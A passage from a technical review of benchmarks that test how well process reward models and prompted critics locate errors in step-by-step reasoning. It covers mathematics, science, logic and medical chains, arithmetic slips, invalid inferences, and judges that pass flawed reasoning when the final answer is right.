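Some of the other labels have a similar problem. In one case, the problem is to find the product of four factors, each 1 plus a cosine. The first seven steps correctly reduce this to a product of squared sines. Step 8 proposes using the formula for a sum of sines, which doesn't help with a product. Steps 9 to 11 state and apply that formula correctly. The first false equation is in step 12, which gets the values of a sine and a cosine wrong. PRMBench counts all of these steps from step 8 on as wrong and files the case under false statements.

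ReasonEval-7B, one of the PRMs, gave steps 8 to 11 scores between 67 and 79 out of 100, then gave step 12 a score of 49, just low enough to flag it. According to the labels, it missed four errors before catching one, but those four steps were a bad plan and three true equations, and step 12 was the first false equation. Math-Shepherd-7B, another PRM, missed the false equation. It gave a score of 73.8 to both step 12 and step 13, which repeats the wrong result in simpler form.

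PRMBench also has a ninth category, multi-solution consistency, in which the open PRMs average 95.3. Its 165 cases contain no errors, so the score reflects only how many correct steps a detector accepts. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scores 99.8 in this category but flags only 13.0 percent of the wrong steps in the benchmark as a whole.

Song and colleagues group the cases that contain no errors with missing conditions and deception under "sensitivity". This group averages 69.7 and looks easier than "soundness", the group for false and contradictory statements, which averages 60.0. Without the error-free cases, the sensitivity average falls to 57.0, below the soundness average.

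The open PRMs are also weak on missing conditions in the biology, chemistry and physics versions of the benchmark. In all three subjects, their average score is lower on missing conditions than on any other category except redundancy and circular logic. The best detector, Qwen's larger PRM, is an exception in physics, where it scores 72.9 on missing conditions and 71.1 on both contradictions and domain inconsistency. In mathematics, it scores 60.3 on missing conditions and more than 70 on each of the other two. More than a third of the steps in the science versions are wrong, which makes a high PRMScore easier to get, but this should raise scores in every category.

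All these scores are for models available by early 2025. Detectors have improved a great deal on ProcessBench since then, so the levels in the table are out of date. The order of the categories may still hold, but these results cannot show whether it does.

### Natural errors in science and logic

LSR-Ben, from May 2026, contains 3,595 solutions generated by 15 language models and labeled by human annotators, which avoids the problem of GPT-4o determining what an error looks like. The solutions cover four sciences and five kinds of logic problem, and about half contain an error. As in ProcessBench, a detector has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

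Sun and colleagues broke down the results by error type for the four best PRMs and the four best prompted critics. They use "FP" (false positive) for the share of flawed solutions in which a detector flags a step before the first error. "FN" (false negative) is the share in which it passes every step up to and including the first error, even if it flags a later step. In the remaining flawed solutions, the detector picks exactly the right step. Neither measure includes correct solutions, so FP differs from the false alarm rate.

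| Error type | PRMs: too early (FP) | PRMs: too late or never (FN) | PRMs: right step | Critics: too early (FP) | Critics: too late or never (FN) | Critics: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | 14.1 | 67.2 | 18.7 | 23.8 | 28.9 | 47.3 |
| Factual (contradicts the problem) | 21.7 | 51.2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 22.1 | 54.1 |
| Computational | 22.3 | 54.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 | 36.3 | 35.8 |
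| Logical | 23.8 | 50.5 | 25.7 | 30.0 | 25.1 | 44.9 |
| All, including "others" | 22.7 | 52.7 | 24.6 | 28.6 | 26.6 | 44.8 |

Sun and colleagues conclude from the FN figures that PRMs are weakest on knowledge-based errors and critics on computational ones. But FN alone can mislead, because a detector that flags a step before the real error is not counted as missing it. GPT-5.5 has a lower FN than Gemini-3.8-flash (18.1 percent compared with 24.4 percent), but it flags too early in 41.7 percent of the flawed solutions and finds the right step in 40.2 percent. Gemini-3.8-flash finds the right step in 51.3 percent.

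To allow for this, one can count only the solutions in which a detector passed every step before the error. In those solutions, the PRMs flagged 22 percent of knowledge-based errors, 30 percent of computational errors, 34 percent of logical errors and 35 percent of errors that contradicted the problem. The critics flagged 62, 50, 64 and 71 percent, in the same order. PRMs are still weakest on knowledge-based errors and critics on computational ones, and both do best on errors that contradict the problem.

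The evidence that the PRMs are weak on outside knowledge looks fairly strong. Three of the four correctly locate a smaller share of knowledge-based errors than of any other type. The exception, VersaPRM, was trained on subjects beyond mathematics and locates 21.7 percent of knowledge-based errors but only 12.8 percent of computational ones.

The evidence that the critics are weak on computation is less convincing, because it comes from two of the four models. Kimi-K2 missed 54.7 percent of the computational errors and GPT-5.5 missed 43.2 percent, but DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 18.9 percent, its lowest miss rate for any error type. The benchmark also has only about 150 computational errors, so a gap of a few points for a single detector could easily be chance.

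Error types also vary by subject, with computational errors concentrated in chemistry and logical errors in the logic problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B finds the faulty step in 43.3 percent of the flawed solutions to inductive problems, which ask for the rule behind some examples, and in 4.5 percent of those to abductive problems, which ask for the cause of an observation. Its average rate for logical errors therefore describes neither kind of problem well.

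These figures probably understate what the critics can do now. Sun and colleagues switched off the critics' extended reasoning when they compared detection rates by error type. In a separate test with it switched on, GPT-5.5's average score on the benchmark rose from 50.1 to 58.9, but Gemini-3.8-flash gained only 0.6 points. Sun and colleagues don't report which types of error account for the gains.

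### Injected errors in medicine

Zheng and colleagues built MedPRMBench to test whether detectors notice faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. Each of its 6,500 questions comes with a correct chain and a corrupted one, and the errors belong to 14 types adapted from or added to PRMBench's. In one case, a chain invents the result of a blood test for a tumor marker and relies on it in later steps, but still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma, a rare tumor, so a check of the final answer would miss the error.

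Three language models wrote the errors, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. The labels are still open to dispute. When physicians independently marked the steps of 1,000 candidate chains a second time, they agreed with the first marking on 84.7 percent of steps (kappa = 0.69).

Zheng and colleagues also trained a detector, which the other two benchmark papers did not do. They trained Qwen3-8B, a general language model, as a PRM on another 6,870 questions built in the same way. It flags 75.7 percent of the wrong steps and 4.8 percent of the correct steps in corrupted chains. The table gives its detection rates for the six error types they single out when discussing their results, next to the PRMScores from their main table.

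| Type and how the error was made | Trained PRM: detection rate | Trained PRM: PRMScore on chains with this type | Nine leading critics: average PRMScore on the same chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative correctness: alter a number | 97.5 | 88.3 | 72.7 |
| Multi-solution consistency: dismiss alternatives | 96.8 | 89.3 | 74.6 |
| Deception resistance: insert a distractor | 95.5 | 87.5 | 67.0 |
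| Safety awareness: remove a safety check | 68.8 | 85.1 | 72.9 |
| Evidence-based soundness: replace a medical fact | 67.2 | 85.2 | 70.6 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity: delete a needed step | 53.4 | 84.1 | 71.4 |

The PRMScore for each error type is calculated from whole corrupted chains, which can contain up to three types of error. The main table scores each chain once under every type it contains, so the score for deleted prerequisites also reflects any other errors in those chains, such as altered numbers or invented test results. This overlap narrows the differences between types. The trained PRM's scores across all 14 types lie within about five points of each other, although its detection rates for the six types in the table are as much as 44 points apart. The detection rates come from a separate count that links each wrong step to its own type.

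The trained PRM does best when the error is visible in the text. An altered number can contradict the patient's details, and an inserted distractor is a sentence that a detector can flag. Deleting a step leaves nothing to flag, so a detector has to identify a later step that lacks support. That fits the low detection rate for deleted prerequisites, and the result for removed safety checks is similar.

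This explanation doesn't fit replaced facts, since the false fact is in the text. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the medical knowledge to recognize it. Zheng and colleagues describe missed prerequisites and safety checks as the PRM's weakest types, but in their results the PRM catches replaced facts slightly less often than removed safety checks.

Only overlapping scores are available here for the critics, so their results by error class are less clear. The nine leading models, which include GPT-5.4, Claude-Opus-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, average 64.5 on chains with redundant steps and 67.0 on chains with distractors, their two lowest results. Their scores on chains with deleted prerequisites are in the middle, but this doesn't show that critics handle omissions well, because other errors in those chains could be raising the scores.

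The score for redundancy is probably low because the benchmark's task definition does not list repetition as an error. Under that definition, a step is wrong if it contains a medical mistake, flawed logic, missing prerequisite reasoning or a contradiction with the patient's details. A critic that follows the definition would pass a repeated true statement and lose points for it, whereas the trained PRM was trained on thousands of examples of what this benchmark counts as an error. The same may be true of distractors, if some of them are accurate but irrelevant.

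The trained PRM's high rates are therefore partly due to testing it on the same kind of data it was trained on. Zheng and colleagues ran it on PRMBench without further training, and it flagged 24.7 percent of the wrong steps there. PRMs trained on mathematics also miss most errors in MedPRMBench, where the best one that they could test properly flagged 31.7 percent of the wrong steps. The 97.5 percent rate for altered numbers comes from a detector whose training errors closely resembled its test errors, so it is not a reliable estimate for numerical errors in general.

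### Overlooked errors and false alarms

Sun and colleagues also conclude more generally from LSR-Ben that PRMs tend to overlook errors and prompted critics tend to over-report them. The claim about PRMs has good support. The four PRMs passed the first real error in 52.7 percent of the flawed solutions, about twice the critics' 26.6 percent. In PRMBench, the 14 open PRMs flagged 35.5 percent of the wrong steps on average, while four proprietary critics flagged 55.2 percent.

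Whether the critics over-report errors more than the PRMs depends on what counts as over-reporting. In the flawed solutions, the critics flagged a step too early more often than the PRMs, 28.6 compared with 22.7 percent of the time. In the correct solutions, the PRMs among the same eight detectors raised more false alarms. Averaged over the nine subjects, they wrongly flagged a step in about 38 percent of these solutions, compared with about 27 percent for the critics.

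The PRMs Universal-PRM-7B and VersaPRM output scores instead of verdicts, so Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on small samples from each subject. Both PRMs still wrongly flagged about half of the correct solutions, compared with about 18 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Gemini-3.8-flash, a prompted critic, wrongly flagged about 13 percent and located roughly twice as many errors as the Qwen model.

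The other two benchmarks also have exceptions in both directions. In PRMBench, Song and colleagues prompted seven openly available language models as critics. These models flagged 24.2 percent of the wrong steps on average, fewer than the PRMs did. MetaMath-13B, a mathematics model, flagged 6.3 percent. In MedPRMBench, the prompted critic QwQ-32B caught 85.7 percent of the wrong steps but passed only 15.9 percent of the correct ones. Meditron3-8B, a medical model prompted in the same way, caught 9.7 percent of the wrong steps and passed 96.4 percent of the correct ones.

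PRMs can also flag too many correct steps as wrong. Med-PRM-Reward, an earlier medical PRM, caught 83.8 percent of the wrong steps in MedPRMBench, more than the new PRM, but had so many false alarms that its PRMScore was only 56.1. GPT-5.4, which had the highest PRMScore of the critics at 75.4, caught 79.0 percent. Its score implies that it flagged about a quarter of the correct steps, roughly five times the new PRM's rate.

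PRMs trained on mathematics overlook many errors, particularly outside mathematics. Over-reporting is common among the stronger critics, but it depends on the model and setting, and some critics do not over-report.

### The three benchmarks on the five classes

The next table groups the results by the five classes of error, giving detection rates for PRMBench and MedPRMBench and the share of errors located at exactly the right step for LSR-Ben. Numbers in the same row are not comparable across benchmarks because the tasks, subjects and detectors all differ, but the order of the classes within each column can be compared.

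| Class | PRMBench: 12 open PRMs | LSR-Ben: 4 PRMs | LSR-Ben: 4 critics | MedPRMBench: trained PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | No separate type | Computational, 23.0 | Computational, 35.8 | Altered number, 97.5 (loose fit) |
| Invalid inference | Step contradiction, 40.6 (in part) | Logical, 25.7 | Logical, 44.9 | Dismissed alternatives, 96.8 (in part) |
| Premise error: given condition misread or misused | Domain inconsistency, 38.6 (in part) | Factual, 27.1 | Factual, 54.1 | No rate among the six types |
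| Premise error: omission | Missing condition, 28.6 | No separate type | No separate type | Deleted prerequisite, 53.4; removed safety check, 68.8 |
| Unsupported factual claim | False statement, 42.3; confident hallucination, 51.5 | Knowledge-based, 18.7 | Knowledge-based, 47.3 | Replaced medical fact, 67.2 |
| Planning error | No separate type | No separate type | No separate type | No separate type |

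The most consistent result is that omissions are detected least often. They have the lowest rate in the PRMBench column, and deleted prerequisites have the lowest in the MedPRMBench column, even though that column's PRM was trained on examples of such deletions. LSR-Ben contains natural errors but can't confirm this result because it groups omissions with other logical errors. Language models were used to create the omissions in both benchmarks that isolate them, and omissions that a model makes on its own could be easier or harder to detect.

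Unsupported factual claims vary the most in difficulty ranking across the three benchmarks. They are the easiest class for PRMs in PRMBench, the hardest in LSR-Ben and among the harder ones in MedPRMBench. The subject probably explains much of this variation. A false statement in a mathematics solution often conflicts with another part of the solution or with a rule that a mathematics-trained detector has seen many times, while a false statement about a drug or an enzyme may not conflict with anything else in the text. The critics in LSR-Ben did much better on these errors than the PRMs, which also suggests that missing knowledge is a large part of the problem.

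The ranking of arithmetic slips also differs between benchmarks. Altered numbers have the highest detection rate in MedPRMBench, but in LSR-Ben both kinds of detector catch computational errors less often than logical ones. The two benchmarks may be testing different skills. Changing a patient's potassium level from 3.1 to 5.1 creates a mismatch with the case description, which a detector can find by comparing two numbers. To find a natural miscalculation, it usually has to redo the calculation. By the definitions used here, some of the altered numbers would count as misread conditions rather than arithmetic slips.

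Detectors catch misread conditions relatively often in LSR-Ben, where both kinds of detector locate contradictions of the problem more often than any other type of error. PRMBench has only a partial counterpart, domain inconsistency, which means using a rule outside its proper setting. The open PRMs catch this error less often than they catch contradictions. The two results are compatible because a detector can find a contradiction of the problem by comparing two passages, while finding a misapplied rule requires knowledge of when the rule holds.

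## Arithmetic and algebra slips

Detectors vary widely in how many numerical errors they catch. The trained medical PRM flagged 97.5 percent of altered numbers, but the four PRMs in LSR-Ben located only 23 percent of computational errors. A numerical error is easier to catch when it leaves a false equation that a calculator can check, such as 24 × 17 = 418, and when the detector redoes the calculation.

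### Slips and similar errors

A shop buys 24 boxes at $17 each, pays $38 for delivery and sells everything for $600. The boxes cost 24 × 17 = $408, the total cost is $446 and the profit is $154. A solution could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | Line in the solution | Is the equation true? | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 24 × 17 = 418 | No | Redoing the multiplication |
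| Wrong rule applied consistently | 24 × 17 = 20 × 10 + 4 × 7 = 228 | No | Redoing the multiplication |
| Miscopied number | 24 × 71 = 1,704 | Yes | Comparing the line with the problem |
| Correct calculation of the wrong quantity | 600 / 24 = 25, so the profit is $25 | Yes | Asking what the 25 stands for |

In a slip, the model chooses the right operation but carries it out wrongly. The wrong rule in the second row multiplies tens by tens and units by units, and leaves out the other products. If the chain showed only 24 × 17 = 228, a reader couldn't tell this from a slip without seeing the same mistake in other multiplications. A chain that states the rule as a fact about multiplication makes an unsupported factual claim. The difference between a slip and a wrong rule matters to someone repairing the model that wrote the chain, but a detector can catch both in the same way.

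Misreading a given number, as in the egg problem, is a premise error, but miscopying a result from earlier in the chain is closest to a slip. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) classes miscopied symbols, spelling slips and inconsistent units as "incidental mistakes" if they don't change the final answer.

### Checking a step by recomputing it

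Arithmetic and algebra slips are the easiest reasoning errors to check because a single step contains the inputs, the operation and the result. A checker doesn't need to understand the problem or know anything about the world. To check 24 × 17 = 418, a program computes the left side, gets 408, and marks the step wrong because the result doesn't match 418. A shortcut such as checking only the last digit can miss an error like this, since 4 × 7 ends in 8 and so does 418.

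An algebra program can check a step by subtracting one side from the other. If a step expands (x + 3)² to x² + 9, the difference is 6x, which is not always zero, so the expansion is wrong. Substituting x = 1 also reveals the error, because the left side is 16 and the right side is 10.

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, put a check of this kind in front of a PRM or critic. A small language model turns a candidate solution into a short program, a code interpreter runs the program, and the model compares the output with the solution. The system then picks the solution y with the highest value of

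f(x, y) × r(x, y)

where x is the problem, f is 1 if the solution passes the program check and 0 if it fails, and r is the score from the PRM or critic. A solution that fails therefore gets 0, however highly the PRM rates it. Kang and colleagues report that the check improved both PRMs and critics. With it, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, choosing among several of its own answers, outperformed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of competition problems.

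The interpreter's arithmetic is reliable, but the model still has to write a correct program. If the program uses the same wrong plan as the solution, the two results will agree and the check will miss the error. A faulty program can also cause a correct solution to be rejected.

Kang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using tools. They consider judging whether a + b = c when a and b are below some limit M. The number of possible triples grows with M³ and is about 2 billion when M is 1,000. They argue that a nearly optimal learner without a tool must store information that also grows with M³, while a learner with a perfect tool needs to store none. This treats sums as unrelated facts, but column addition is a short procedure that covers all of them, so the argument applies better to a model that memorizes sums than to one that has learned to add.

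### Checking without a calculator

Kang and colleagues also had two Llama models judge sums of three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model became much less accurate as the sums got longer, but letting it write and run code removed most of this decline. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed about the same, so the sums were not long enough to show where it would start to fail.

Some models have trouble with much shorter sums. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four small models word problems that add two single-digit numbers, such as 5 + 8. Each problem came with a correct solution and one containing an error, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly. Tossing a coin would succeed 25 percent of the time, and calling everything valid would never succeed. When the error was in the sum itself, the models scored as follows:

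| Model | Pairs judged correctly (percent) |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 |
| Phi-3-Mini-3.8B | 89.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 |

The two Qwen models are the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from one model's mathematical training. Phi-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27 points across the eight sentence templates, which suggests that it depended heavily on the wording.

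Bertolazzi and colleagues then traced which parts of each network produced the verdict. They found that the models relied heavily on attention heads (components that relate one place in a text to another) that compared the numbers in the solution. This comparison took place in the middle layers, before the later layers had fully worked out the sum. When the researchers fed information from the later layers back into earlier ones, the models became much better at detecting errors. This supports the explanation that the models could compute the right sum but did so too late to use it in the verdict.

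Comparing the numbers within a solution catches the slip if the solution says that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gives Jane 16 apples, but not if it says that 5 + 8 = 16 and then gives her 16, because those numbers agree. Natural slips often look like the second case, since a model tends to carry its wrong result forward. A critic that writes out its own calculation first can probably avoid this problem, because the text then contains the right sum to compare against.

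Larger models also miss numerical errors, as GPT-5.5 often did in LSR-Ben with its extended reasoning switched off.

A detector can also look for signs of a slip without redoing the calculation. In *NeuReasoner*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) monitor a model's neurons while it writes. They found sharp spikes in activity during faulty steps and trained small networks to recognize the pattern. This could give an early warning, but it requires access to the model's internals. They group calculation errors with faulty derivations, so a spike doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

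### Planted operators and numbers

Researchers can test whether a detector locates a slip by planting one at a known position. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) took correct solutions to grade-school problems and either swapped one operator or changed one number, leaving the final answer unchanged. Their detector is trained on examples of good and bad solutions, without step labels, and scores every token (a word or part of one). It places the error where the score drops most between consecutive tokens.

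The table gives the percentage of errors located within 1 or 7 tokens, with the rate expected by chance in parentheses. In the last column, the detector scores blocks of 15 tokens instead of single tokens.

| Model behind the detector | Within 1 token | Within 7 tokens | Within 7 tokens, block scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
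| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

The 86.1 percent result is the highest, but chance would give 56 percent. The 65.8 percent result is more impressive, because chance would give only 12 percent. All three detectors learned something about where the planted errors were.

The detectors would probably do worse on natural slips, because Fanconi and colleagues trained them on solutions with flipped operators and altered numbers, the same kinds of changes as in the test. Every test solution also contained an error, and the method always picked a location, so the results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a correct solution.

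The planted errors also leave a clue that natural slips often lack. If someone changes 408 to 418 in the first line of the shop solution and leaves the rest alone, the next line still reads 408 + 38 = 446. A detector can detect the mismatch without multiplying anything. Fanconi and colleagues show a natural error, where the score drops at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4", but that equation is true, so the mistake there must be something other than a slip.

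*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) removes this clue. GPT-5 writes a reasoning chain with an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible calculation and stops immediately afterwards, so no later line can reveal the right value. This tests whether a reasoning model recovers from the slip, which is a different task from flagging it in a finished solution.

### Numerical errors that escape the check

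Suppose four partners split the shop's costs and a solution says (24 × 17 + 38) / 4 = 114, when the right value is 111.5. A calculator handles this as easily as a single multiplication, but a model without one has to work out two intermediate results that the text doesn't show. Putting the work on one line also gives the detector one step to flag instead of three. Kang and colleagues' tests on longer sums suggest that small models would find such lines harder, although those tests used only addition.

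Conflicting numbers in a long document are even harder to catch, because there may be no false equation to recompute. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (*ProReviewer*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to review scientific papers by reading them section by section and keeping a log of claims and evidence. They tested it on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. Its reviews mentioned 27 percent of all errors and 29 percent of those in results. The best competing system, built on a 397-billion-parameter model, mentioned 21 and 26 percent, respectively.

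Fang and colleagues then examined 50 altered results that their system had missed. In about half of these cases, the system had not checked the altered value against the relevant table or figure. In one, a changed table entry meant that a paper's method no longer beat a competing method, but the system logged the claimed improvement as supported without checking that entry. The system reads only text, so it couldn't have checked a value that appeared only in a figure.

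Looking up the number doesn't always help. People audited 172 entries in the system's logs and found that 22 misrepresented the paper. One contained a value from the wrong row of a table, attributed to a different experimental setting. A program can easily compare two numbers, but a person or program first has to find the right two to compare.

The same limit applies to the failures described in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), which include financial summaries that miscopy or wrongly combine figures from earnings reports, and clinical systems that misread a decimal when comparing doses. The paper recommends external tools where reliability matters. A calculator would correct a badly added total, but it would not detect a misread dose.

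Algebra can also pass a check when it holds only under an unstated condition. For example, √(x²) = x is true for x = 5 but false for x = −5, where the left side is 5, so a checker that tries only positive values will miss the error. Similarly, (x² − 9)/(x − 3) equals x + 3 except at x = 3, where the fraction is undefined. Algebra programs commonly cancel the shared factor without reporting the exception. If the solution later needs x = 3, it contains a premise error, specifically an omission, even though the program accepted the algebra.

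### How a slip spreads

When the shop solution starts with the slip, its later equations are true but their results are wrong:

| Step | Is the equation true? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 17 = 418 | No | 408 |
| 418 + 38 = 456 | Yes | 446 |
| 600 − 456 = 144 | Yes | 154 |

A detector that recomputes each equation flags only the first step. As with the power-of-zero chain, its detection rate depends on whether the labels mark the later steps as wrong. A detector that flags all three steps raises two false alarms if the labels mark only the original slip.

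Some detectors are likely to flag the steps after a slip because of how they work. Gan and colleagues score the whole chain up to each step, so every score after the slip covers text that contains it. In Fanconi and colleagues' example of a natural error, the scores stay low after the first mistake. For ProcessBench, Gan and colleagues report the first step whose score falls below 0.5. Only the first error counts on ProcessBench, so both detectors in the shop example would get full credit.

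Benchmarks can record where an error started. Li and colleagues build test cases in a format that lists altered steps separately from wrong steps. In their template, step 6 is wrong although nobody altered it. With both lists, researchers can separately measure how well detectors catch planted errors and errors inherited from earlier steps.

A slip may also have no effect on the answer. In an example from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a benchmark that combines logic with arithmetic, a model gets 26,047 instead of 25,913. It then has to take the smaller of −69 and 88 times that number minus 96. The second value is over 2 million with either number, so the answer is still −69. The solution scores 1 for its answer and 0.6 for its reasoning. Another solution has a slip only in its last calculation and scores 0 for its answer but 5/6 for its reasoning.

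The model may also correct its slip, for example by writing 418 and later replacing it with 408. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a step is itself correct, even if the chain reaches the right answer. The judge reads the later steps and looks for corrections that trace back to that step. Under this rule the line with 418 is still wrong, whereas a label based on whether the chain succeeds could mark it as correct.

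## Invalid inferences

Redoing a calculation exposes most arithmetic slips but not invalid inferences, which may consist entirely of true statements. An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. In an informal chain of reasoning, the premises are the conditions in the problem, the results of earlier steps and the background facts that any reader at that level would accept.

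Validity is separate from truth. "12 is even, so 12 is divisible by 4" reaches a true conclusion through an invalid inference, since 10 is even but not divisible by 4. "Every multiple of 3 is odd, and 12 is a multiple of 3, so 12 is odd" is a valid inference from a false premise. A detector that checks only whether each statement is true would miss the invalid inference in the first argument.

### What a detector has to compare

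| Kind | Example | What the detector must hold together |
|---|---|---|
| Non sequitur | a + b = 10, so a and b are both below 10. (12 and −2 also add up to 10.) | The step and the statement it cites |
| Contradiction of an earlier step | Step 2 shows that x is positive. Step 9 solves x² = 9 and picks x = −3. | Two steps, however far apart |
| Circular argument | If n² is even, n must be even, because only even numbers have even squares. | The claim and everything offered in support of it |
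| Reversed implication | Multiples of 6 are even. n is even. So n is a multiple of 6. | The step, the rule and the direction of the rule |
| Generalization from one case | n² + n + 41 is prime for n = 1, so it is prime for every n. (For n = 40 it is 41².) | The case checked and the range claimed |
| Theorem applied without its conditions | 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), so 1 + 2 + 4 + … = −1. | The step, the value of r, and the condition that r lies between −1 and 1, which the text may never state |

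A non sequitur, a reversed implication and a generalization from one case can each fit into two neighboring sentences. A detector that compares only neighboring sentences can't find a contradiction between steps that are far apart, and a chain of 20 steps has 190 pairs that might conflict. To catch a misapplied theorem, a detector needs a fact from outside the chain. A small change in wording can also turn a misapplied theorem into a premise error or a false claim, as in the earlier Pythagorean theorem example.

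A circular argument can span the whole chain. Suppose step 3 supports A with B, step 6 supports B with C, and step 9 supports C with A. Each link may be valid, so checking the links one at a time finds nothing wrong. A detector that checks whether each statement has support so far could flag step 3, because it uses B before anything in the chain supports it. A detector that checks only whether B is true would not flag the circularity.

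None of the classification schemes compared earlier has a separate class for reversed implications or generalizations from one case, so those benchmarks give no detection rates for either. The evidence on invalid inferences mostly concerns circular arguments, gaps and steps in the wrong order.

### Bad reasoning with the right answer

A detector can reject a solution with a wrong answer without finding the faulty step. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, removed this shortcut by building solutions with flawed reasoning and correct answers. (They are a different team from the one behind LSR-Ben.) They began with correct solutions to grade-school and competition problems and made 1,001 flawed cases of four types, which they then checked by hand:

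- Circular reasoning (256 cases): a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote the solution so that it asserts the answer without deriving it.
- Missing reasoning (228 cases): the solution lacks an essential step.
- Shuffled reasoning (259 cases): the steps are in random order, so some of them use results that the chain has not reached yet.
- Missing premises (258 cases): the problem lacks one of its conditions, and the unchanged solution uses that condition anyway.

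The two control sets had 861 solutions each. One paired valid reasoning with right answers, and the other paired flawed reasoning with wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues wanted to compare how well models produce reasoning with how well they evaluate it. They had nine reasoning models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, solve the original problems and grade solutions from 0 to 3. They told the models to grade strictly on the reasoning and gave them six graded examples, including a shuffled solution that earned 1 point. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting a flaw.

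They also tested four trained judges. Three were PRMs: Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, its 72-billion-parameter version, and GenPRM-7B, which writes critiques. The fourth, Jev, grades a solution as a whole. The two Qwen models rejected a solution if any step scored below 0.5. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each group judged correctly.

| Judge | Valid reasoning, right answer | Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | Flawed reasoning, right answer |
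|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.3 | 93.8 | 67.8 |
| Four trained judges, range | 79.3–89.8 | 69.5–93.8 | 41.6–67.8 |
| Nine prompted reasoning models, range | 90.5–96.6 | 97.4–99.9 | 25.2–83.4 |
| 195 people, average | 83.1 | 80.3 | 74.5 |

Every reasoning model solved at least 94.7 percent of the problems, yet GPT-5 caught only 51.6 percent of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer, and the older o1 caught 25.2 percent. Claude Fable 5 caught the most, 83.4 percent. People solved 80.8 percent of their problems, and their gap between solving and evaluating was 6.3 points, compared with at least 43 for GPT-5.

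The human participants had an easier test because they saw only grade-school problems. The models also graded solutions to competition problems and did worse on those. The gap within each group is therefore more informative than comparing people's 74.5 percent directly with any model's score.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught more flawed solutions in both sets than any other trained judge, but it also rejected more valid ones. It caught 91 percent of the circular solutions and 49 percent of those with missing reasoning. Its overall detection rate implies that it caught about 65 percent of the other two types combined.

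The detector flagged 49 percent of the solutions with a missing step and 20.7 percent of the valid ones, so it was 2.4 times as likely to flag a solution with a missing step. Sun and colleagues describe the 49 percent as essentially chance level, which is too harsh given that difference. For circular solutions, the ratio was 4.4.

### How much the answer influences the verdict

The detector's drop from 93.8 to 67.8 percent suggests that it partly judges the answer instead of the reasoning. If it judged only the reasoning, a right answer at the end of a bad argument should make no difference.

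But the two sets of flawed solutions also contain different kinds of flaws. For the wrong-answer set, Gemini 3 Flash wrote ordinary mistakes such as miscalculations, wrong formulas and misread problems. The right-answer set has gaps, reordered steps and empty assertions. Some of the drop could be because this second kind of flaw is harder to find.

The timing of the PRM's scores also complicates the explanation. On the solutions with wrong answers, the lowest score so far had on average fallen below 0.5 before the middle of the chain. This type of PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so the early drop can't have been caused by an answer that appears only at the end, but it could have been caused by a wrong intermediate number. Except in the circular cases, the solutions with right answers consist of steps from correct solutions, so their intermediate numbers are normally right.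 A detector that judges results, including intermediate ones, would therefore show the same pattern as one that looks ahead to the answer.

When the PRM missed a flaw in a solution with a correct answer, its lowest score stayed above 0.8 on average and followed nearly the same path as for valid solutions. A higher threshold would therefore catch few of these cases without also rejecting many valid solutions.

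A cleaner test keeps the flawed reasoning and changes only the answer. Sun and colleagues ran this test on four openly available reasoning models, though not on the PRMs. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and increased the whole-number answer by one. In a second version, they left the text unchanged and copied the model's internal activity for the wrong answer into the model as it processed the original solution, a technique called patching. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

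| Model | Answer changed in the text | Internal activity patched in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3 | 85.6 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a valid answer helps cause the mistaken verdicts. The test shows that the answer affects the verdict, but a perfect checker would also reject a solution after someone changed its answer to a wrong one. In one of their examples, GPT-oss-20B first accepts an empty argument about simplifying an expression. After patching, it rejects the solution because a coefficient is 22 instead of 21, but in the excerpt it still doesn't object to the empty argument.

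The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution gives the answer as 20 trucks, citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, which does not appear in the solution. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 noticed a skipped subtraction in a solution, assumed that the student had done it mentally, and also gave full marks.

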